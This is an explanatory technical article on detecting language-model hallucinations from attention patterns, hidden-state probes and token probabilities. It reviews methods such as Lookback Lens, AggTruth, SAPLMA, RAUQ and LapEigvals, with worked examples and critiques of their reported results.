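# Detecting language model hallucinations from attention patterns and interpretable internal features

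## What a hallucination detector can read inside a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Some of the text it writes is hallucinated. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that reads well but is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. A hallucination detector is a separate procedure that gives each answer a score, which is higher when an error is more likely.

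Some detectors use only the text, for example by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. A third family uses numbers from inside the model while it produces the answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence on this family comes from open-weight models, many of them small. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and the four models in its main experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

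### Kinds of hallucination

A factual hallucination is a false statement that a model makes from memory, without a source text. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Dammam, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia.

A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support. In one example, a user supplies a passage about how plastic pollution harms marine life and ocean ecosystems, and asks what the harms are. The model answers that plastic pollution disrupts recycling in cities. This may well be true, but it is a contextual hallucination because nothing in the passage supports it.

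Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, mentions an object that is not in the image. For example, a caption might describe a fork beside a plate when the photograph shows only a plate.

Terminology varies a good deal between papers. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "context-conflicting" for an answer that contradicts itself, rather than one that contradicts a supplied text. The distinction between contextual and factual errors matters for detection because a signal that measures how much the model draws on a supplied passage is of little use when there is no passage.

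### One token's path through the model

Suppose that a model has a passage and a question in its input and has begun its answer. For every token so far, the model holds a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer updates the hidden state in two steps, and both steps are additions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, write them (leaving out a normalisation step) in a form that comes down to this:

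x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Here x is the hidden state that enters the layer and x″ the one that leaves it.

The attention step moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. A layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head turns the current token's hidden state into a query vector, and the hidden state of every token up to and including the current one into a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query and a key gives a score for that token. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the result to the current hidden state. If a head puts a weight of 0.7 on "Riyadh" in the passage and spreads the other 0.3 over the remaining tokens, most of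 what it adds comes from "Riyadh", provided the value vectors are similar in size.

That proviso matters for any detector built on attention, because attention weights record only where a head takes information from. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the query and key matrices determine this, while the value and output matrices determine what the head passes on.

The feed-forward block then processes the current token alone. Each of its neurons has one set of weights that determines how strongly it activates on a given hidden state, and another that determines what it adds to the state when it does. Researchers often treat the block as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the hidden state triggers a neuron that adds the associated information. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may activate for several unrelated things, so some researchers train a sparse autoencoder.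 This separate network rewrites a hidden state as a sum of directions, called features, from a set that typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the state has entries. Only a few features are active at a time.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The system picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

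At every token, a detector can record the weights of each attention head, the activations of neurons or sparse-autoencoder features, the hidden state after each layer and the next-token probabilities. These per-token values must then be combined into a verdict on the whole answer. Wang and colleagues describe five ways to do this: pool all the tokens, use only the first, use only the last, test each token separately, or slide a window along the answer. With the last two, one flagged token or window is enough to mark the whole answer as a hallucination. Li and colleagues average the hidden states over the answer's tokens by default.

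### Plain probes and mechanism-based detectors

The most direct way to use hidden states is to collect many of them, label each "true" or "false", and train a classifier. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced the best-known early version, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which was built to detect factual errors. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to continue with a remark about past misconceptions than one that has written "The Earth orbits the sun", so the hidden states after the two sentences should differ. A model can still write the false sentence because it fixes each token before generating the next. Few correct endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence with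 a false claim about dwarf planets.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They generated the sentences for the first five topics from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gives the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through an open-weight model, either OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7b, and recorded the hidden state at the final token after one of five layers. They then trained a small network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to predict from these states the probability that a sentence is true. They tested it on each topic in turn after training on the other five. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b, where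 guessing gives 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model, which suggests that the wording alone does not reveal whether a sentence is true.

SAPLMA is a plain probe, a classifier trained on raw hidden states with no account of what those states do in the computation. Its inventors had reason to expect that the hidden state would carry some information about truth, but they had no theory of where or in what form, so they compared several layers. The best was the 20th in OPT-6.7b and the 16th in Llama-2-7b. For sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the best layer was the 28th, and they say they have no good guess why. The method is still in use. Li and colleagues include it among their 16 detectors, and *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, sweeps over layers and applies it at the one that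 works best on a development set.

A mechanism-based detector uses inputs chosen to fit a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. For example, *Lookback Lens* (2024) detects contextual hallucinations based on the hypothesis, as *LEMON* (2026) describes it, that a token is more likely to be a hallucination if the model attended mainly to its own earlier words instead of the input when producing it. For each head, the detector therefore compares attention to the input with attention to the answer so far, and it does not use hidden states. It still needs roughly 1,000 to 2,000 annotated examples to train a classifier on these comparisons. Both kinds of detector can learn from labels, but their designers choose the inputs for different reasons.

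The term "black-box" has two meanings that conflict here. Many authors, including Li and colleagues, use it for a detector that has access only to the output text. Li and colleagues call detectors that use token probabilities "gray-box" and those that use internal signals "white-box", which makes SAPLMA white-box. But people also call a system a black box when nobody can explain how it reaches its results, and SAPLMA's classifier is very much a black box in that sense. The term "plain probe" avoids the ambiguity.

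A mechanistic hypothesis might improve a detector in two ways, and experiments can test both. First, the detector might find errors better than a plain probe does. There is a decent argument that it shouldn't, because the hidden state already contains the sum of what the attention heads and neurons have added, and a classifier with enough examples can pick out whatever is useful in it, including things that nobody thought of. Second, the detector might transfer better, meaning that it keeps working on new tasks, domains and models without retraining. The hypothesis looks more promising here. If it describes how models in general produce unsupported text, it ought to hold for new subjects too, whereas a probe may have fitted itself to peculiarities of its training set. But a hypothesis that is true of only one model or one kind of task would give no such advantage.

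### Scores, tests and labels

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. For example, a detector might give three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four correct answers' scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than three. The detector therefore ranks ten of the twelve pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83, sometimes written as 83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

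AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector flags every answer above 0.5, it gets five of the seven right. If all the scores were halved, it would flag nothing and get four right, but the AUROC would still be 0.83. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the 28th layer had a similar problem on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. With the cut-off at 0.5, its accuracy was only 64% because it rated too many sentences as true, yet its AUROC was 0.76. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off of about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

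A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. For example, a detector might flag 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 40 of those and 190 correct answers, so more than four in five flags are mistaken.

What the detector is tested on matters just as much. In held-out testing, researchers set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest. Li and colleagues do this within each dataset, using 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The test answers are new, but they come from the same kind of question as the training answers. A transfer test uses a different kind of data. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topic is a mild transfer test, since the classifier is tested on sentences about cities after training on every other topic, though most of the sentences still come from similar tables.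 *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the same classifier but mixes the topics before splitting the data at random, so sentences about cities appear on both sides of the split. Results from the two set-ups are not comparable, even though they are reported under the same method's name. Even a small change in the data can break a probe. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which had trained only on affirmative statements, failed to generalise to negated ones.

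These figures all measure agreement with labels. When sentences are built from a table, researchers can take the labels from it. Free-form answers are harder to label because a correct answer can take many forms. One option is human annotation. Azaria and Mitchell had three people check each of the 245 generated sentences by web search. The judges agreed with one another 97.8% of the time on average, and the majority verdict became the label. Even so, some labels are debatable. All three judges marked as false a sentence saying that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that this is true in winter.

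The cheaper option is to use a language model as the judge. Li and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the task, the reference answers and the model's response, and have it label the response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They exclude abstentions from the scoring. The reliability of these labels depends on the judge and the information it is given. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the human labels on 84.4% of Azaria and Mitchell's generated sentences, but it had no reference answers, so that figure is a poor guide to how a judge with references performs. If the judge makes random mistakes, a perfect detector will score below 1. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a classifier trained on them can learn to reproduce them and be scored as correct when it does.

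### Changing the internals

A signal can predict errors well without contributing to them. Zhang and colleagues point out, for example, that a probe may recover information the model never uses. To test whether a component matters, researchers change it, commonly in one of three ways, and observe the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers zeroed the neurons active mainly on Chinese text, and the model switched to answering in English.

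Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs, or scales a component up or down. A common way to get the direction is to average the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In an experiment on a sentence that places the Space Needle in Seattle, Meng and colleagues added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" dropped sharply. They then copied hidden states from an undisturbed run into the disturbed one, one position and layer at a time, to see which ones raised the probability of "Seattle" again.

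## Attention to the supplied text versus the model's own words

*Lookback Lens*, by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, computes a "lookback ratio" that compares each attention head's attention to the context with its attention to the answer so far.

To compute it for one head at one token, take the head's attention weights on the context tokens and average them. Call the result C. Then average the weights on the answer tokens written so far, and call that A. The ratio is

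lookback ratio = C / (C + A)

It lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the average context token gets as much weight as the average answer token, and lower when the average answer token gets more.

Suppose the context has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the context and 0.2 on the answer. Then C is 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008, A is 0.2/20 = 0.01, and the ratio C/(C + A) is 0.0008/0.0108, or about 0.07. This low ratio suggests that the head ignores the context, although the context gets four fifths of its attention. If the answer grows to 100 tokens and the split stays the same, A drops to 0.002 and the ratio rises to 0.0008/0.0028, or about 0.29. The ratio therefore depends on the length of the answer even when the head divides its attention in the same way. It also depends on the length of the context. With 500 context tokens and 20 answer tokens, the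 same split gives about 0.14.

Averaging does correct for the length of the context. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 1,020 tokens would put 98% of it on the context, because the context is longer, but its ratio after averaging would be 0.5. Most heads, however, need not spread their attention evenly. If a head always put 0.2 of its attention on the word just written and the rest on the context, its ratio would rise with every new word.

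Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratios over a span of text. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the span is free of hallucination from a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. The ratios were chosen as inputs because of the hypothesis about attention, but the weights and their signs are learned from labelled examples. More attention to the context raises the probability for heads with positive weights and lowers it for heads with negative weights.

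### Results on Llama-2

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat summarise 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o compared each response with its source and marked any unsupported phrases. By this measure, 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers were correct.

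To check GPT-4o as a judge, people reviewed 70 of its verdicts on summaries and found 68 correct. After two more reviewers, recruited online, checked each summary, the majority still found 68 correct. These summaries came from XSum, a different news dataset from CNN/DM, which supplied the training labels. The reviewers saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. A similar check of 50 verdicts on Natural Questions answers found 47 correct.

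The detector was then evaluated in two tests. The first used spans whose boundaries GPT-4o had already marked, so each span was either entirely hallucinated or entirely clean. The second used every possible window of eight tokens and counted a window as hallucinated if it overlapped a marked phrase at all. The second test is closer to real use, where nobody has marked the boundaries. The baselines were plain probes on three layers and two text-only entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another. One entailment model was trained on the same data as the detector, and the other was a strong existing model trained on roughly 731,000 examples.

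The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The transfer columns hold the scores on the other task.

| Detector | Training task → transfer task | Spans: train | Spans: test | Spans: transfer | Windows: train | Windows: test | Windows: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing entailment model | other data → summaries | – | – | 76.6 | – | – | 57.1 |
| Existing entailment model | other data → questions | – | – | 58.6 | – | – | 61.8 |
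| Entailment model, same data | questions → summaries | – | – | 55.1 | – | – | 53.0 |
| Entailment model, same data | summaries → questions | – | – | 71.0 | – | – | 64.9 |
| Probe, layer 32 | questions → summaries | 100.0 | 89.6 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 56.1 |
| Probe, layer 32 | summaries → questions | 100.0 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 59.4 |
| Probe, layer 28 | questions → summaries | 100.0 | 91.4 | 83.6 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
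| Probe, layer 28 | summaries → questions | 100.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 97.2 | 95.2 | 58.8 |
| Probe, layer 24 | questions → summaries | 100.0 | 92.0 | 81.3 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 58.3 |
| Probe, layer 24 | summaries → questions | 100.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 58.3 |
| *Lookback Lens* | questions → summaries | 98.3 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| *Lookback Lens* | summaries → questions | 97.7 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 66.0 |

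(The layer-24 probe has the same three window scores in both directions, which may be a copying error.)

With marked spans, the ratio detector and the layer-28 probe perform about equally well. They are level on questions, the ratio detector leads on summaries by 88.8 to 83.3, and each does better in one direction of transfer. They differ more with windows. After training on questions, the probe scores higher than the ratio detector on held-out questions (97.3 against 87.1) but lower on summaries (57.7 against 66.1).

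Chuang and colleagues write that their detector's advantage over the probes is larger with sliding windows, but this is true only of transfer. On the training task, every probe beats the detector by 9 to 12 points. They also say that the probes overfit, but the 97.3 is a score on held-out windows. The detector's winning transfer score of 66 is modest, since it means the detector rates a clean window as more suspect than a hallucinated one about a third of the time. The probes' weak transfer doesn't seem to result from the choice of layer. Joining four layers gave 58.8 and 59.2 on the two transfer tests, and averaging all 32 gave 57.3 and 59.2.

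The probes' scores above 97 are probably inflated. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, reproduced the original results using the same responses and labels, but noticed that the random split could put parts of one response into both the training and the test data. Neighbouring eight-token windows share seven tokens, so a classifier could score well by recognising a response it had already seen. A probe with 4,096 inputs has more capacity to do this than a detector with 1,024.

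Frasca and colleagues kept each response entirely in either the training set or the test set, and scored single tokens. On Natural Questions, the best probe scored 73.0 and the ratio detector 70.8, or 71.9 when they also tuned its regularisation, which limits the size of the learned weights. On CNN/DM, the probe scored 71.3 and the ratio detector 71.9, or 74.4 with tuning. Single tokens are harder to judge than windows, so the new split doesn't explain all of the fall from 97, but the probe's ten-point lead disappeared. The ratio detector also lost part of its transfer advantage. It scored higher than the probe when moved from questions to summaries (68.6 to 63.4), but lower in the other direction (62.0 to 63.8).

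They also tested the ratio detector on longer inputs. After training on CNN/DM sequences of up to about 1,200 tokens, it scored 73.9 on sequences of up to 2,700, about the same as before, so its sensitivity to length did no visible harm there. However, the count covers article and summary together, and most of the extra tokens presumably belong to the articles, so this test provides little evidence about long answers.

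### A larger model, and choosing between drafts

The abstract of *Lookback Lens* describes transfer from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one "without retraining", meaning that the detector itself is not retrained. The detector cannot be applied directly to Llama-2-13b-chat, which has 1,600 heads, because no head in one model has an obvious partner in the other. *LEMON* found no correlation between the ratios of heads at matching positions even in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have equal numbers of heads. Chuang and colleagues therefore ran both Llama models over the same answers, all written by the smaller one, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the small model's 1,024 ratios from the large model's 1,600. The existing detector then takes the predicted ratios as input. This method needs no new hallucination labels, but it does require running the training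 examples through the new model and fitting the regression.

With marked spans, a detector carried over from the 7B model to the 13B model scored substantially lower than one trained on the 13B model's own ratios. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, it scored 73.5, compared with 84.0 for the 13B model's own detector. In the reverse direction, the scores were 78.2 and 84.3. When both training and testing used questions, they were 80.6 and 93.3. Chuang and colleagues describe this same-task result as closer to the 13B model's own, but it is the largest drop of the three. With windows, the drops were under two points, but the detector trained on the 13B model itself scored only 60 to 64, which left little room for a drop.

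The detector can also steer what the model writes, in a procedure called guided decoding. It can't choose between two candidates for the next token, because the model computes its attention before either one exists. Instead, the system samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, scores each by its attention ratios, keeps the best and repeats. The procedure was tested on 1,000 XSum articles with a detector trained only on CNN/DM. GPT-4o judged 58.6% of the summaries correct, compared with 49.0% when the model took the most probable token each time.

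Sampling alone doesn't explain the gain, since the same procedure with probes as the scorer reached only 47.5% to 48.9%. The ratio detector matched the entailment model, which reached 59.0% after training on 731,000 examples, with a tiny fraction of the data. Its advantage over the probes was much smaller on Natural Questions, where decoding guided by the ratio detector raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2% and decoding guided by the probes reached 73.0% to 73.9%.

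GPT-4o labelled the training data and graded the XSum summaries with the same prompt, so a systematic mistake by GPT-4o would have made the detector look better than it was. The procedure also takes longer, because the model must write eight drafts of every chunk, and it fails whenever all eight are wrong. It leaves the model's attention unchanged, whereas *COMPASS* (2025) runs an attention-only detector during generation and, when the risk of hallucination looks high, rescales heads that appear to rely on the context.

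### Adding up attention to the passage

*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure that sums a head's attention weights on the supplied passage, without comparing them with the weights on the answer. In the worked example, if the whole context were passage, the sum would be 0.8 for both the 20-token and the 100-token answer. The sum also leaves out the system prompt and the question, which the lookback ratio counts as context, so changes to the instructions should affect it less.

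The sum of a head's attention to the passage tends to shrink as the answer grows, because each new answer token takes some of that attention. Matys and colleagues therefore propose an extra input to the detector, the passage's length as a percentage of the model's total input at each step. They also describe each token using the attention weights from the following step, when that token is part of the input, because the weights computed while the model is choosing a token don't depend on which token it chooses.

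Three other variants also use attention to the passage but replace the sum. One measures how similar the attention patterns of a layer's heads are, another uses entropy to measure how widely a head spreads its attention, and a third, JS-Div, measures how far a head's pattern is from the layer's average.

Matys and colleagues tested all this on four open-weight models, with eight-token windows, logistic regression and labels from GPT-4o. A human expert who annotated 75 samples agreed with GPT-4o at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent but leaves room for a good many disputed labels. Even their same-task test used a new dataset: after training on Natural Questions they tested on HotPotQA, another question-answering set, and after training on CNN/DM they tested on XSum. For Llama-2-7b-chat the AUROC percentages were:

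| Detector | Questions → HotPotQA | Questions → XSum | Questions → CNN/DM | Summaries → XSum | Summaries → HotPotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 24 | 71.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| *Lookback Lens*, retrained | 75.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| AggTruth sum, selected heads | 72.3 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| AggTruth sum, all heads | 72.7 | 58.2 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 66.0 |

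The ratio detector does well when trained on questions, but when trained on summaries and tested on questions it scores close to chance, where its inventors had reported 66.0. The inventors' published classifiers did no better on this data, scoring 50.6 on both question sets. Matys and colleagues suspect the cause is the detector's reliance on the whole prompt. That is plausible, since they used a different prompt, but they didn't isolate the cause.

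Their own best row is optimistic because they tried several ways of selecting heads and reported the one with the smallest average shortfall on the three test sets, a choice that requires the test labels. With all heads included, the sum scores 58.2 from questions to XSum, worse than both the probe and the ratio detector. From summaries to questions, the selection makes almost no difference, and the sum beats the ratio detector by 14 to 20 points but the probe by only 2 to 3.

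On the other three models, Matys and colleagues compared only AggTruth and probes, because the code for *Lookback Lens* was hard to adapt beyond Llama-2. After training on summaries, the layer-24 probe on Llama-3.1-8B beat AggTruth's JS-Div variant on HotPotQA by 86.0 to 76.6, but lost to it on Natural Questions by 85.3 to 76.8. On Gemma-2-9b, the last-layer probe trained on CNN/DM scored 31.6 on HotPotQA, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Matys and colleagues take this as proof that probes are unstable, although a probe eight layers earlier scored 60.4 on the same test. AggTruth's Sum variant scored 74.9.

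Both methods also need the attention weights, which common fast implementations of attention don't return. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) aims to reduce the resulting overhead.

### Does low attention mean an unsupported answer?

The direct evidence mostly supports the idea that models attend less to the supplied passage when they hallucinate. Matys and colleagues tested whether each head's average feature differed between supported and hallucinated text. For most of their models and datasets, the summed attention to the passage was significantly higher for supported text in a majority of heads, and for some datasets in nearly all of them. But attention to the passage tends to fall as an answer goes on, so errors that cluster late in answers would produce the same difference in overall averages. *HaloProbe* (2026) found a similar problem in vision-language models, which attend less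 to the image overall when naming hallucinated objects than real ones, but often as much or more when objects at the same position in the caption are compared.

*Lookback Lens* gives many heads negative weights, so more attention to the context on those heads counts towards a verdict of hallucination. This fits poorly with the simple idea that attention to the context indicates a faithful answer. The negative heads also help detection. With marked spans, detectors trained on questions and tested on summaries scored 75.4 using only the 100 heads with the most positive weights, 74.4 using the 100 most negative, and 82.8 using the 100 largest weights, positive or negative. Using all 1,024 heads gave 85.3. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself and so should attend to the answer, but they did not test this.

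Matys and colleagues found that the heads' signals are strongly correlated with one another, which could explain some of the negative weights. A regression on correlated inputs can give one of them a negative weight merely to offset another, so a negative weight doesn't prove that the head, taken alone, attends more to the context during errors.

*Lookback Lens* did worse in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025). The paper used RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 responses with the hallucinated phrases marked, and had Llama-3-8B read responses that other models had written. It scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that are flagged. *Lookback Lens* scored 20.5 on question answering, 0.6 on turning data into text and 0 on summaries, because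 it labelled almost everything as supported. The paper's own detector, which uses only attention among the answer's tokens and ignores attention to the passage, scored 56.3, 55.3 and 42.7.

This result is less damning than it looks, because hallucinated tokens are rare in RAGTruth and a detector that ranks tokens sensibly can still score 0 on F1 if its cut-off is wrong. Ogasa and Arase also used a much more expressive classifier, a small transformer instead of logistic regression. Chuang and colleagues had already argued that attention is more meaningful when a model processes its own output than when it processes text it didn't generate. The result does show that a detector can find many contextual hallucinations without directly measuring attention to the context. Attention to the answer and attention to the prompt may still overlap as signals, since a head that gives more weight to one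 has less to give to the other.

Averaging attention scores may hide the signal. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used attention to look for unsupported statements in clinical summaries, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the labeller. On Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, only the peak attention score, not the average, did meaningfully better than chance. On HuatuoGPT, a model fine-tuned for medicine, the signal was spread more evenly across the tokens of a sentence. In a general-purpose model, a well-supported sentence may therefore have a low average if it rests on one or two words the model attended to strongly.

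A model can also attend strongly to the context and still answer wrongly. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports that models often identify the relevant words in a passage but give them too little probability when generating the answer. Sometimes models attend to parts of the prompt that aren't useful. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) found that, in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the heads that best separate hallucinated from supported answers often attend strongly to the first token when the answer is hallucinated. Many of these heads copy earlier text and attend to the first token when they find nothing to copy. Because that token is part of the prompt, the lookback ratio counts this as attention to the context. Logistic regression can compensate by giving such a head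 a negative weight, but this departs from the hypothesis behind the ratio, that more attention to the context means less hallucination.

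## The overall shape of the attention map

*Lookback Lens* and AggTruth need a supplied passage. Other detectors use the pattern of attention weights across the whole text, and some also work on factual questions.

### Attention to the preceding token

The simplest such pattern is the attention weight from each token to the one before it. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, found heads in which this weight drops when the model writes something false. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. The reference answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model mentioned a falcon. In one head in layer 29, the weight on the preceding token was fairly high through most of the answer but fell sharply at "falcon".

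They propose that the weight reflects how naturally a token follows from the previous one. A model that is making something up relies more on general expectations about the topic, so its attention moves away from the immediate context. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the heads.

Their detector, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), combines this weight with the probability of each token. In every layer it uses the head that gives the most weight to the preceding token, averaged over the answer. It then computes a confidence c for each token in turn:

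c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α · pᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, aᵢ is the chosen head's weight on the preceding token, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.2 and the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. If the head's weight on the preceding token is 0.8 for both the second and third tokens, the confidences are 0.9, 0.74 and 0.65. If the weight for the second token is instead 0.1, they are 0.9, 0.23 and 0.33. The third token's confidence halves, although its own probability and weight haven't changed, because it depends on the second token's confidence. The score is designed this way because a model that has written a wrong word may be very confident about what comes next.

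A layer's uncertainty is the average of −log c over the answer, which is 0.28 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. RAUQ computes this average for every layer in the middle third of the model and takes the highest value.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on twelve datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation. Its average AUROC over four models with 7 to 10 billion parameters was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, which uses only the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The gap is wider on their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ scored 0.413 and perplexity 0.370.

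Most of the score's performance comes from the token probabilities. A version that used the chosen heads' attention without the probabilities reached only 0.144. The level of the attention weight also appears to be more informative than a sudden drop, which seems to matter less than the falcon example suggests. Replacing the weight in the formula with its difference from the head's recent or running average, or with its ratio to that average, lowered the result to between 0.289 and 0.366.

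RAUQ needs almost no fitting. It chooses heads without labels, and picking one fixed head per layer from 100 validation examples per task made no real difference (0.394 against 0.395). The only constant to set is α, which is 0.2 for base models and 0.9 for instruction-tuned models. At 0.9, the attention term has a tenth of the weight.

This makes RAUQ look very good in transfer tests. On ten datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.432. *Lookback Lens* averaged 0.495 when trained on the dataset it was tested on but 0.166 when trained on the others, and SAPLMA fell from 0.316 to 0.027. However, perplexity averaged 0.385, which also beats every trained detector that had to transfer. Most of RAUQ's advantage over those detectors comes from not having been trained, and its use of attention adds a little.

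RAUQ is also poor at detecting errors the model makes confidently. Of the 20 TruthfulQA answers it scored as least uncertain, half were wrong, and most of the wrong answers repeated common misconceptions.

### Eigenvalues and attention sinks

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat a head's attention map as a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are links. They hypothesise that hallucinations accompany bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Their detector, LapEigvals, therefore uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that can help to find bottlenecks:

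L = D − A

A is the attention map, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token that receives attention. D has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which holds the average weight each token receives from itself and all later tokens. A map for three tokens might look like this:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
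| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a matrix, and they usually take some work to compute. But no token can attend to later ones, so every entry above the diagonal of L is 0, and the eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries. Each is the average weight a token receives minus the weight it gives itself:

- Token 1: (1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 − 1 = −0.4
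- Token 2: (0.4 + 0.7)/2 − 0.4 = 0.15
- Token 3: 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

The eigenvalues therefore retain little information about the graph. A token gets the same value whether one later token attends to it strongly or several attend to it weakly, so it is doubtful that the eigenvalues measure bottlenecks.

The eigenvalues may instead reflect attention sinks, which are tokens that draw heavy attention whatever they mean. A large eigenvalue belongs to a token that receives a lot of attention from later tokens and gives little to itself, which fits a sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful still has to put its weight somewhere, often on a sink. Heavy attention to sinks could therefore be a sign that the model found nothing relevant to draw on.

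The first token is the best-known attention sink, but LapEigvals captures it only indirectly. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is never above 0. If every later token attended only to the first token, every eigenvalue in the map would be 0.

The detector takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every head, which for Llama-3.1-8B gives up to 102,400 numbers per answer. A standard compression method reduces these to 512, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each from labelled answers. Binkowski and colleagues tested the detector on six question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

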